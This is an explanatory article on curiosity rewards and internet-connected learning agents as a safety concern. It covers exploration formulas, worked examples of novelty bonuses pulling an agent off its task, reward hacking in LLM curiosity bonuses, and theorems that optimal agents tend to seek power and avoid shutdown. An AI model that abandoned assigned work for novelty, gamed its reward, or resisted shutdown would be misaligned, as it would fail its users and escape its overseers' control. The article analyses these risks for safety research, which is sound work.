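# Curiosity-driven and internet-connected learning agents as a safety concern

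## What are curiosity-driven and internet-connected learning agents?

A curiosity-driven agent is a program that learns by trial and error and gives itself a reward for encountering something new, surprising or informative. An internet-connected learning agent learns or acts on a live network that includes other people's websites, servers and accounts, rather than in a closed simulation. Researchers have built curiosity-driven agents since the early 1990s, mostly to help programs complete mazes and video games that provide little useful feedback. Connected agents became common much later, when companies gave large language models (LLMs, programs that generate text by predicting what comes next) access to browsers, command lines and other tools.

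Safety researchers discuss both curiosity and internet access because each can lead an agent to act in ways its designers did not plan. An agent rewarded for novelty can get more reward by straying from its task, and an agent on a live network can affect people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. It is an open question whether putting the two together creates a new kind of risk or only combines familiar ones. Much of the disagreement comes from loose use of the words "curiosity", "exploration" and "learning".

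### Agents, policies and rewards

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018), for example, uses a nine-room maze in one of its experiments. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal. At each step it can move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 everywhere else.

An agent is a system that observes, chooses actions and is affected by their results. Its policy, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Reinforcement learning is training in which the agent changes its policy to obtain more of a numerical reward. *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (Lopes and Montesano, 2014) gives the quantity to maximise as the discounted total J = Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later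 rewards count for less. The reward of 1 at the end of the maze is a task reward, also called an extrinsic reward, which the designers put there because they want the agent to reach the goal.

At the start of training, the agent has no information about where the goal is, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results are uncertain. The simplest method is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the action that has worked best so far.

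Random action works well enough when rewards are frequent. It fails in the nine-room maze because random turns and steps almost never take the agent from the first room to the last. In every trial that Burda and colleagues ran with the task reward alone, the agent never found the goal, so training had no success to reinforce. Researchers call such rare rewards sparse. The standard hard case is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game whose rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019) found that ε-greedy agents did poorly on it, while agents with an added incentive to explore consistently reached 2,500 points and often scored higher.

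### The curiosity reward and its main forms

The added incentive goes back to 1991, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for observations that its own model of the world failed to predict. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), a position paper co-written by Schmidhuber, traces the idea from that proposal to the present. It also traces the idea back to the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, who described curiosity as a drive triggered by novelty, surprise and complexity.

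A curiosity-driven agent usually learns from the sum rₜ = eₜ + βiₜ, where eₜ is the task reward, iₜ is a curiosity reward that the agent computes for itself, and β sets how much curiosity counts. Burda and colleagues gave the curiosity reward an untuned weight of 0.01 in five Atari games with sparse rewards, and scores improved in four of them. In the maze, an agent with both rewards typically learned to reach the goal every time.

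The forms of iₜ differ in what they treat as new. A visit-count bonus shrinks each time the agent returns to a state: i = 1/n(s) or i = 1/√n(s), where n(s) is the number of visits so far. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) draws on an earlier proof to argue that bonuses that shrink as fast as 1/n, rather than the slower 1/√n, make an agent explore too little for theory to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. Visit counts also stop being useful when states are images, because the agent rarely sees exactly the same frame twice. The 2016 paper instead uses a pseudo-count. A statistical model estimates the probability of each observation from what the agent has already seen, and the pseudo-count is calculated from how much that estimate rises when the model trains on the observation once more. A frame that resembles familiar ones therefore has a high pseudo-count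 even the first time the agent sees it.

Prediction error takes a different route. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, trained a model to forecast the next state from the current state and the chosen action, and set

i = (η/2) ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where φ(sₜ₊₁) is a compressed description of what actually came next, φ̂(sₜ₊₁) is the forecast of it, and η is a scaling factor. The bonus is large when the forecast was wrong. The compression is there for a reason. An agent that tried to forecast raw pixels would find leaves moving in a breeze endlessly surprising, though the leaves have no bearing on anything it does. So Pathak and colleagues trained φ on a side task, guessing which action led from one frame to the next, and a network can do that well while discarding everything the agent neither controls nor feels the effect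 of.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to compute a curiosity bonus without predicting the future. A neural network f with fixed random weights turns each observation x into a list of numbers. A second network f̂ trains on the observations the agent has collected and learns to reproduce those numbers. The bonus is i = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖², which is high for observations unlike any in the training data. Since f always gives the same output for the same x, chance events in the environment do not make its output unpredictable. With this bonus, the best agent often found 22 of the 24 rooms on the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Agents trained on the bonus alone, with no task reward, found more than half of the rooms.

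Information gain measures how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about the world. Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, in *Merits of Curiosity* (2025), compute it as i = KL(P_new ‖ P_old), where P_old and P_new are the agent's estimated probabilities before and after the observation. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is zero when the two are identical.

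Learning progress, another idea of Schmidhuber's from 1991, rewards the improvement in the agent's predictions: i = (error before) − (error after). An observation earns no reward if the agent already predicts it well or will never be able to predict it. Of all the forms, this one best matches the everyday idea of curiosity, but it was also the hardest to use. Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure it, although approximations exist. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), for example, links learning progress to the rise in probability used to calculate pseudo-counts.

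### How the formulas rank the same two places

Two tiles from the grid world in *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) show how far the formulas can disagree. On the solid floor tile, a step forward always leads to the same next tile, while on the ice tile the agent slides somewhere at random. Suppose that the grid has 100 tiles and that the agent has stepped forward 4 times from the floor tile and 100 times from the ice tile, sliding from the ice to each of four neighbouring tiles 25 times. Suppose also that it estimates probabilities as the agents of Gruaz and colleagues do, by adding 1/100 to the count of each outcome and 1 to the total. The figures below are calculated from these assumptions, not measured in an experiment, and can be compared only within a row.

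| Curiosity reward | Floor, 4 visits | Ice, 100 visits | Higher on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count, 1/√n | 0.50 | 0.10 | floor |
| Prediction error, as surprise (−ln of the estimated probability) | 0.22 | 1.40 | ice |
| Information gain from one more visit | 0.0036 | 0.00015 | floor |
| Learning progress (average fall in surprise after one more visit) | 0.04 | 0.00 | floor |

Random network distillation would also give the floor a higher reward than the ice, provided the two tiles look different, because its second network has trained on far fewer pictures of the floor. Only prediction error rewards the ice more, because the agent's surprise there stays close to ln 4, about 1.39, however often it goes back.

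The ranking also changes with experience. If the agent had visited each tile four times, and the ice had sent it to a different neighbour each time, the information gain from one more slide would be about 0.048, roughly thirteen times the gain from the floor. Ice has more outcomes to learn about, so an agent that maximises information gain goes there first and loses its incentive to return only after many visits.

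### Curiosity without a task, and the noisy TV

In their large-scale 2018 study, Burda and colleagues asked what agents would learn if their only reward were curiosity, measured as prediction error. They tested this in 54 simulated environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two-player Pong, two simulated robot tasks and two versions of the maze. They also removed the signal that marks the end of a game, so that death was, in their words, "just another transition to the agent". An agent that is told when it has died can learn a great deal about the intended task from that alone.

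Agents that used Pathak's compressed features scored above a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and agents that used random features did so in 70%. With 2,048 copies of *Super Mario Bros.* running in parallel, the agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Two curious agents playing Pong against each other learned to keep the ball in play for so long that the emulator broke. In Breakout, a game of knocking out bricks with a ball, the agents scored highly because each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated and harder to predict, while losing resets the wall to a pattern the agent has met many times. The agents mostly avoided dying because it sent them back to the familiar beginning.

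In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents failed to beat even random play. Burda and colleagues suggested that the agents did well in other games because game designers make skilled play keep revealing new things, so an agent that seeks new things will play with some skill. Environments that nobody designed as games may not be arranged this way, so the good results may not carry over to them.

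Burda and colleagues had not seen the noisy TV problem in any of the games, so their last experiment recreated it from a thought experiment. They put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. No model could predict the next picture, so an agent rewarded for prediction error could collect reward without going anywhere. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents did reach the goal consistently after much longer training. When outcomes are truly random, an agent with a perfect model still has an expected reward equal to the entropy of the outcome (its average unpredictability), so it seeks out whatever is most random. A weak model or a partial view of the environment has the same effect, even without true randomness.

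Information gain should be immune to this problem, and on the ice tile above it eventually is, but Mantiuk and colleagues found that the delay can be dangerous. In their grid, the ice is next to lava, which ends the episode. Over 10,000 steps, the agent that sought information gain discovered more of the grid than any other, but it often died because it kept testing the ice and slid into the lava. They compared it with an agent that sought empowerment, a measure of how much control its actions give it over what happens next. The empowerment agent never died, but it also never left its starting state. An agent rewarded for the plain sum of the two explored most of the grid and had a better ratio of discoveries to deaths. When Mantiuk and colleagues switched to a more elaborate agent that learns its own description of the world from images, the sum still had an advantage, but a smaller one.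 Their grids are tiny, and they note that such worlds leave out the difficulties of open-ended ones.

A curiosity reward does not always make an agent explore more. Gruaz and colleagues compared six such rewards across many artificial environments and found that their ranking depended heavily on the environment and on how good exploration was defined. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared adults, children and trained agents in Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. Adults explored better than the curious agents on every measure, and agents with a task reward fitted to the game's structure beat the curious agents on most measures.

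### Curiosity bonuses for language models

Sparse rewards became a problem again when developers began training language models with reinforcement learning. Typically, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program marks the answer right or wrong. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that the reasoning steps get no reward signal, and it lists curiosity-style rewards as one of five ways to improve exploration. Another difficulty is that models tend to settle early in training on a narrow set of answers.

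Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, reward a model for answers that are improbable by its own lights. For an answer of T tokens (words or pieces of words), the bonus is the average surprise per token,

B = −(1/T) Σ log π(oₜ | q, o₁ … oₜ₋₁)

where q is the question and oₜ is the token at position t. The total reward is then r + ω·min(|r|/κ, αB). The minimum caps the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward r, so that, with suitable settings, a wrong answer stays a bad result however original it is. The weight ω usually falls as training goes on. Without the cap, Dai and colleagues warn, a model might learn to produce improbable rubbish, a case of reward hacking (collecting reward in a way that defeats its purpose). On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the method gained about 3 percentage points over standard training.

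Other papers vary this approach. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a prediction-error bonus like that of Pathak and colleagues to make a model's output more diverse, and *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) rewards reasoning steps to which the model had assigned low probability. Much of the engineering goes into keeping the bonus from disrupting training. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) adds the bonus only after comparing the answers with one another, so that it cannot distort the comparison. *Count Counts* (2025) filters out scattered and irrelevant bonuses, on the ground that an indiscriminate bonus encourages aimless exploration.

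Amayuelas and colleagues object to calling a bonus curiosity when it depends only on the model's own text, because a model can write unusual sentences without learning anything about the world. The objection seems right for mathematics problems, where there is hardly any world to learn about, but it has less force for agents that act over many steps and get feedback after each one.

Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, trained such agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, and WebShop, a mock online store. After each action, the agent compares the new observation with everything it has seen in the episode. It receives a fixed penalty only if the observation is a repeat. They penalized repetition rather than rewarding novelty because a strong novelty reward could lead the agent to pursue things that are varied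 but irrelevant to the task. They report higher success rates and fewer invalid or repeated actions.

*Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) gave an agent that operates a computer a bonus for each tool call that succeeded, did more than read, and used a combination of tool and arguments that had not come up earlier in the run. On the steps where it applied, the bonus (0.1) outweighed the signal from the task's outcome (about 0.07). The bonus was meant only to get the agent to use tools it already had. Still, it differs from every formula above in a way that matters for safety, because it rewards the agent for making a new kind of change rather than for seeing or producing something new.

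A few systems come closer to the older idea. Amayuelas and colleagues single out AutoDiscovery, which records a language model's stated confidence in a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data. The size of the change, which is essentially a measure of information gain, guides the search for the next hypothesis. They judge that few LLM agents today meet their conditions for curiosity in any meaningful sense.

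### Three causes of exploration

Observers readily call an agent curious when it turns up somewhere unexpected. At least three different mechanisms produce this behaviour, and they need different remedies.

Developers give an agent a curiosity reward by adding a term i to its reward, which makes novelty or information itself part of what the agent learns to maximise. Theorists call an agent with no other goal a knowledge-seeking agent. Developers can lower, cap or delete the curiosity term, but deleting it late may not undo what the agent has already learned. Pathak and colleagues found that habits an agent had picked up from curiosity alone, such as walking down corridors instead of into walls, carried over to a map it had never seen.

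Randomness during training needs no such term. An ε-greedy agent takes some actions at random by design, and developers train language models on answers sampled with some randomness. In *Screenshots or Tools?*, the agent made eight attempts at each training task at a sampling temperature of 1.0 (temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens), but always took the likeliest token in evaluation. Reinforcement learning depends on this variety because it makes successful attempts more probable. If a random action happens to score well, training strengthens it, whether or not anyone wanted the agent to succeed that way. By the end of training, the agent may take that action consistently rather than by chance. Amayuelas and colleagues describe most current LLM agents as exploring stochastically, without curiosity.

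Instrumental information-seeking means gathering information because it helps with another goal. For example, an agent that has to repair a program reads the files first, and one that has to answer a question searches for the answer. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) compares two versions of an agent that looked up passages of text to answer questions. The first earned reward only for a correct final answer. The second earned an extra 0.1 for finding a set of passages that no other attempt in the same batch had found. The first version extended its abilities more. The comparison is weak evidence because a memory conflict on the computing cluster stopped the second run at step 700 of 1,000, but the first version did get better at searching without any reward for novelty.

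Amayuelas and colleagues propose a test to distinguish a curiosity reward from instrumental information-seeking. The tester gives the agent several actions that are about equally useful for the task, checks whether it picks the most informative one, and then checks whether that preference disappears when the curiosity signal is turned off. An agent that seeks information only for the task should show no such preference even with the signal on. The natural check for randomness is to rerun the agent with sampling turned off, though this will not identify a habit that began by chance.

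The limited evidence suggests that current language-model agents investigate too little more often than too much. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) found that agents often do not act on unexpected and highly relevant information that they come across in their surroundings. Extra tools made this worse even as they improved task performance. When one model received an editing tool that it had never used in fine-tuning, it followed up its discoveries between 13.7% and 48.3% less often, in relative terms. These results do not rule out wide-ranging behaviour from the other two causes, since an agent may search widely when its task rewards thoroughness.

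### What "internet-connected" and "learning" mean

An agent is internet-connected if it reads from or writes to a live network, during training or afterwards. Reading covers fetching a page or querying a search engine. Writing covers changing anything on a machine outside the developer's control, such as by posting a comment, submitting a form, uploading a file or running a command on a remote server. The definition is not perfectly sharp, because even a request to read sends data to someone else's server, and access comes in many degrees. But it does exclude some agents that look connected. The store in WebShop is simulated, so an agent's purchases there affect nobody, and an agent that searches a stored collection of texts is not internet-connected either. The game and grid-world experiments all took place in bounded environments, which are settings with known contents that the researchers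 could reset.

"Learning" is the more ambiguous word, because nearly every agent in use has learned at some point, but many no longer do. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the developer freezes the weights at release, the model stops learning and computes the same function for every user from then on, with only its input text varying.

A model may well seem to learn within a conversation, because its predictions improve as results and corrections accumulate. Some researchers regard this as a genuine form of inference. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that the predictions improve, but note that the improvement disappears when the text that produced it drops out of the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once.

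Learning after release requires something that lasts longer. One option is to store experience in memory. Two LLM agents do this: Reflexion stores written reflections on its failures, and Voyager builds a library of working code that it can reuse. Their weights stay fixed, but their past experience affects what they do later. The other option is to keep changing the weights, as in research on continual learning, where a model learns a stream of new tasks and has to avoid forgetting the old ones. Agents that alter their own model, memory, tools or workflow through experience are also called self-evolving agents.

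These properties occur separately far more often than together. The agent that played *Montezuma's Revenge* had a curiosity reward but no internet access. A browsing assistant with frozen weights and no stored memory is connected to the internet but no longer learns. None of the experiments described so far involved an agent that combined a curiosity reward, write access to the live internet, and weights that kept changing after release.

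## How can seeking novelty widen what an agent does?

A curiosity reward can draw an agent outward even though the formulas make no mention of tools, accounts or permissions. The argument runs in a loop:

1. Every visit to a state lowers the bonus there, so the places an agent has visited most soon earn it almost nothing.
2. The largest bonus then lies at the edge of what the agent has reached so far, and training strengthens whatever behaviour takes it there.
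3. Some of what the agent picks up at the edge changes what it can do next. It may be a skill, a tool, a login or a permission.
4. States that were out of reach are now a few steps away, and the agent has visited none of them. The edge has moved outward, and the loop starts again.

The game *Montezuma's Revenge* gives a small example of how seeking novelty can widen what an agent does. Some doors open only with a key, so an agent seeking new rooms also has to collect keys. The area it has explored stops growing only when the level has no more rooms.

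Steps 1 and 2 follow from how the novelty bonus is calculated. Gruaz and colleagues set it at −log p(s), where p(s) is the share of the agent's visits so far that went to state s. Over a long run, the average bonus per step is −Σ p(s) log p(s), the entropy of the agent's visits, which is largest when the agent divides its time equally among all the states it can reach. In simulated worlds of 100 states, novelty-seeking agents quickly came close to an equal division. The derivation doesn't depend on the number of states, so the same agent would also spread out across a larger world.

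Steps 3 and 4 are less certain. An agent that looks only one step ahead takes a key because the key is new, and benefits from it by luck. An agent that plans further can go back for a key it has seen many times to reach unseen rooms behind a door, but only if its model of the world connects the key to those rooms. Even with planning, an agent may not find every way out. The novelty-seeking agents of Gruaz and colleagues planned ahead, yet they were among the worst at discovering new states in heavily branched mazes. They sometimes chose a route to a rarely visited place over an action they had never tried, and so missed whole branches.

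### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers. An agent receives a reward of 0.3 for each step it spends on its task. It can also reach any of 99 other states in one step from anywhere, and the Nth visit to each gives a reward of 1/√N. The agent always takes the step with the highest immediate reward.

The Nth visit to a state earns more than the task as long as 1/√N > 0.3, which means N < 1/0.3² ≈ 11.1. The eleventh visit earns 0.302 and the twelfth 0.289. The agent therefore visits each of the 99 states 11 times and returns to the task after 99 × 11 = 1,089 steps. By the agent's own reward, exploring is the better choice, since it earns about 527 over those steps, compared with about 327 for doing the task throughout.

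If the 99 states are replaced with a network that always holds a page the agent has not opened, first visits no longer run out. The bonus formula is the same, so each new page is worth 1.0. That is more than the 0.3 for work, so the agent never goes back to work.

A designer can multiply the bonus by a weight, which changes the result as follows.

| Weight on the bonus | Steps away from the task, 99 other states | Steps away from the task, endless new pages |
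|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,089 | no end |
| 0.5 | 198 | no end |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 at first, halving every 1,000 steps | 495 | about 1,740 |

On the endless network, the agent permanently leaves its task if the fixed weight on novelty is above 0.3 and stays on it if the weight is below 0.3. Burda and colleagues used a much lower weight, 0.01, in Atari games with sparse rewards. But when a task gives no reward for hundreds of steps, even a tiny bonus is the largest reward available most of the time, so a weight that low is not necessarily safe.

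### Similar pages, fading bonuses and noise

The endless network example assumes a crude measure of novelty that counts every page as a separate state. Pseudo-counts and random network distillation generalise across similar pages, so after a few thousand product pages from one shop, the next one gives the agent very little reward for novelty. Suppose a learned measure treats each page as another visit to its type, and the network has 99 types. The agent then returns to its task after 1,089 steps, however many pages there are. How long it stays away from the task therefore depends on how fast new types of page appear.

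*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. It gives examples of how novelty can run out. A person reading Wikipedia's articles on elliptic curve cryptography would exhaust them fairly soon, while the whole encyclopedia would last until the reader's memory was full. AdA, an agent trained on a space of 25 billion task variants, stopped surprising human observers with new abilities after about a month of training, because the tasks were not rich enough and its neural network was too small. These examples concern novelty to a human observer rather than to the agent, so the comparison is loose, but they suggest that a huge number of states does not guarantee endless novelty. The live web is broader than either example,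 and other people keep adding to it. How long it would keep a learned bonus above a task reward is an empirical question that we cannot settle with simulations of 100 states.

If an agent's novelty model forgets old pages as it learns new ones, the agent again earns a bonus for visiting the old ones, which could prolong the distraction.

The simplest remedy is to fade the bonus, as Dai and colleagues usually do. This suits a training run that has an end. In *The Barbados 2018 List of Open Issues in Continual Learning*, Schaul, van Hasselt and colleagues (2018) explain that it is less suitable for an agent that keeps learning, because designers may want such an agent to keep looking for something better if the world keeps changing. They also warn that some standard exploration principles may be unsuitable for worlds too big to cover, because those principles encourage an agent to try everything.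 Designers of internet-connected agents face both problems.

Noise weakens the moving-edge argument. In the simulations of Gruaz and colleagues, agents rewarded for surprise learned the map and then spent much of their time in the one room where actions had random results, which held 16 of the 100 states. This is the noisy TV problem, and here it shrinks the area the agent covers. Agents rewarded for information gain instead drifted towards random behaviour once they had little left to learn. The moving-edge argument therefore fits count-like bonuses best. It fits information gain while there is still something to learn, and raw prediction error only where there is little noise.

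### Wanting to know and wanting to be able

In the moving-edge argument, new abilities are a by-product of looking for new states. Another line of research rewards ability directly. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined empowerment as the information capacity of the channel that runs from an agent's actions to what it later senses. For a single step, the formula is

E = max I(Sₜ₊₁; Aₜ)

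where Aₜ is the action, Sₜ₊₁ is the next observation, and I is their mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the action reveals about the observation. The maximum runs over all possible ways of choosing actions, because empowerment measures what the agent could do and not what it does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction that is also titled *Empowerment*, explain the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle in sight.

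In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach 4 states has 2 bits of empowerment, and a tool that brings the total to 16 raises this to 4 bits. The same formula applies to longer sequences of actions. On a grid where the agent can step in four directions or stand still, it can reach 13 squares in two moves from an open area, which gives 3.7 bits, but only 6 from a corner, which gives 2.6 bits.

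Randomness lowers an agent's empowerment. If an agent on an icy tile slid in a random direction whatever action it took, its empowerment there would be zero, but an agent rewarded for surprise would keep going back.

A curiosity reward encourages an agent to know more, while an empowerment reward encourages it to become able to do more. Salge and colleagues stress that empowerment "is not designed to *explore*", since an agent with high empowerment in a barely known world has no reason to look around. They regard it as a complement to curiosity. Simulations by Gruaz and colleagues support this. Agents that estimated their empowerment from experience avoided unknown areas. Where they had no data, they assigned equal probability to every result of every action, so they calculated that their actions would make no difference there. When the researchers gave them a correct map, the same agents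 spent most of their time in the room with the most exits.

Knowledge and ability still reinforce each other. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent has in principle from the control it believes it has, and finds that believed control rises as the agent explores, even without an explicit reward for empowerment. A curious agent may therefore become more capable without any drive towards capability. An agent rewarded for empowerment may do very little until it has learned what its actions do in some other way.

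### Why most goals favour keeping options open

An agent might also seek new abilities because they help with its task. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned part of this claim into a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

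The setting is a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for where each action leads from each state. A reward function assigns a number to every state. An optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

A small example shows how the theorem works. An agent at a fork can go left to a dead end, A, or right to a room that leads to three other dead ends, B, C and D. It stays for ever in the dead end it reaches, so it should head for the one with the highest reward. There are 24 ways to distribute four different rewards among the four dead ends. A gets the highest reward in 6 of them, so going right is optimal in the other 18.

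The general proof uses the same shuffling idea. If the options to the right include a copy of those to the left, then for every reward function that favours going left, swapping the rewards between the two sides gives one that favours going right. At most half of the shuffled versions can therefore favour going left. Turner and colleagues show that an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited time will therefore usually avoid being shut down, because shutdown is a single state with no way out. In Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal not to die immediately, although most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

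They also define a measure of power at a state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the total discounted reward of an optimal policy that starts at s, R(s) is the reward for already being at s, and E averages over many reward functions. They prefer this to empowerment, which in its usual form counts only where the agent can end up after a set number of steps. In one of their examples, two states have the same empowerment for any number of steps, but only one of them lets the agent choose an intermediate stop and a final destination independently. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version of empowerment that avoids this problem by counting the whole path and letting each action depend on what has happened so far.

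The optimal action can differ from the one that gives an agent the most power. Turner and colleagues built a small environment in which going north gives more power than going north-east (3/4 against 2/3), but when rewards are random, going north is optimal only a third of the time. This can happen because power is an average over goals, so large gains for a few goals can outweigh small losses for many.

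### From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorem makes several assumptions that limit how far it applies to trained agents. It covers optimal policies, and trained agents are rarely optimal. It assumes a finite world that the agent observes in full. The world must also contain the copies that the shuffling requires, and irregular randomness can break them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

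The word "most" also needs care because it counts shuffled reward functions as if each were equally likely, whereas designers try to choose good ones. Training then produces one agent, which may not pursue its reward function at all. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) drops the requirement that agents be optimal and extends the result to any decision-maker that can be steered towards many different outcomes by changing its settings. But its prediction for trained agents holds only insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on.

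The theorem applies only weakly to actions that a connected agent can easily reverse. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move back and forth between two states in one step, both states give it almost the same power, provided the agent cares enough about the future. So an agent hardly gains power by opening a web page it can close again. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent has much reason to create an account today if it could just as easily create one tomorrow. It applies most clearly to choices that permanently close off a set of options.

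Philosophers disagree about how much the instrumental convergence thesis shows. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that fears of AI disempowering humanity rest on a strong version of the thesis that none of its leading defences establishes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports Gallow's finding that randomly chosen desires bias an agent's choices but don't guarantee them, and that one of these biases is towards choices that leave more choices later. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that the thesis contains at least some truth but may not predict much, since ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing the agent's goals. He thinks it predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

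Tarsney's objection seems especially strong for agents on a network. It is hard to say whether read access to a large database gives an agent more power than write access to a small server without knowing the agent's goal. The theorem supports a general expectation that capable agents will avoid dead ends, but it does little to predict which permissions a particular browsing agent will seek.

### What a curiosity reward adds

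The theorem does not apply directly to a curiosity reward, because it requires each state to have a fixed reward, and a novelty bonus falls with every visit. One could include the agent's whole history in the state, but then no state would recur and the world would no longer be finite.

A curiosity reward makes an agent's behaviour easier to predict in one respect, because part of its goal is known. Other things being equal, a count-based bonus favours whatever leads to more unseen states, and we can predict this without averaging over possible goals. The incentives created by a task reward and a curiosity bonus also grow differently, as a calculation shows. Suppose an agent can move to any of K pages in one step or stay where it is. In one case, its task gives each page a fixed random reward between 0 and 1. In the other, it earns only a bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has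 visited the page, and spreads 1,600 steps evenly over the pages.

| Pages within reach | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, in bits | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| POWER (expected reward of the best page) | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Total novelty bonus over 1,600 steps | 154 | 297 | 553 |

The agent with the fixed task soon has little to gain from more pages, because one of those it can already reach is probably close to ideal, and it goes there and stays. Over long runs, the agent with the novelty bonus earns a total reward of roughly 2√(KT), where K is the number of pages and T is the number of steps. Quadrupling the number of pages therefore nearly doubles its total, whatever the pages contain, as long as it has time to visit them. An agent that plans ahead would give up more to reach extra pages if it had the novelty bonus than if it had an ordinary task.

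Seeking novelty gives an agent an incentive to see more, which is weaker than an incentive to control more. Read-only access to a large archive could satisfy a curious agent for a long time. Permission to change things adds value for the agent only when the changes produce states it has not seen or lead to them. Developers can accidentally strengthen the incentive to make changes, as with the bonus for new tool calls in *Screenshots or Tools?*.

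Curiosity can also lead an agent to give up options. Turner and colleagues consider a robot crossing a room with a vase in it. Optimal policies tend not to break the vase straight away, because that would leave the robot with fewer options. But a novelty bonus rewards the robot for seeing the broken pieces. A far-sighted curious robot might break the vase only after seeing everything it could do with the vase intact, while a short-sighted one might break it first.

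## What does theory say about exploring where mistakes cannot be undone?

Most reinforcement-learning theory assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no mistake is permanent. This excludes cases such as a robot breaking a vase that it cannot repair. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied thorough exploration without this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They proved, under one mild condition, that an agent certain to learn optimal behaviour in every computable environment will eventually cause any event that stays within its reach, including its own destruction.

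### Why theorists assume that mistakes are reversible

Theorists usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, the reward it misses by not following the best policy from the start. An algorithm that starts with no information keeps its regret low in the long run by trying every action often enough to estimate its worth. In an ergodic environment, a bad trial sets the agent back only by the time it takes to recover. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that theorists also make errors recoverable in other ways, such as returning the agent to its starting point at regular intervals.

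Without some such assumption, an algorithm can guarantee very little. Plaut and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward for ever and another leads to low reward for ever. The agent cannot tell which is which, so it has to guess, and it gets only one guess.

An average can also hide a permanent loss. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, less 1 point for each time step. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route takes 10 but crosses a crowd, where somebody wrecks the robot on an average of one trip in a hundred. The direct route earns an average of 0.99 × 90 = 89.1 points per trip, against 80 for the safe one. But a wrecked robot makes no more deliveries, so the expected total from the direct route never passes 8,910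 points, however long the robot was meant to work. The safe route has the higher expected total from the 23rd trip onwards.

Baumann and colleagues also apply the word "ergodic" to rewards. They call a reward process ergodic if the average reward across many robots at one moment equals one robot's average reward over a long time. These averages differ on the direct route, because any single robot that keeps using it will almost surely end up earning nothing.

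### Knowledge-seeking agents

To study exploration without the ergodic assumption, theorists use idealised agents that consider every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a program could calculate. The best known is AIXI, which no computer could run exactly. It starts with some degree of belief in each environment, giving more to simpler ones. It then updates these beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes whichever action has the highest expected reward.

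*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) proposes an agent of this kind that has no reward. It needs no teacher because its only goal is to explore its world.

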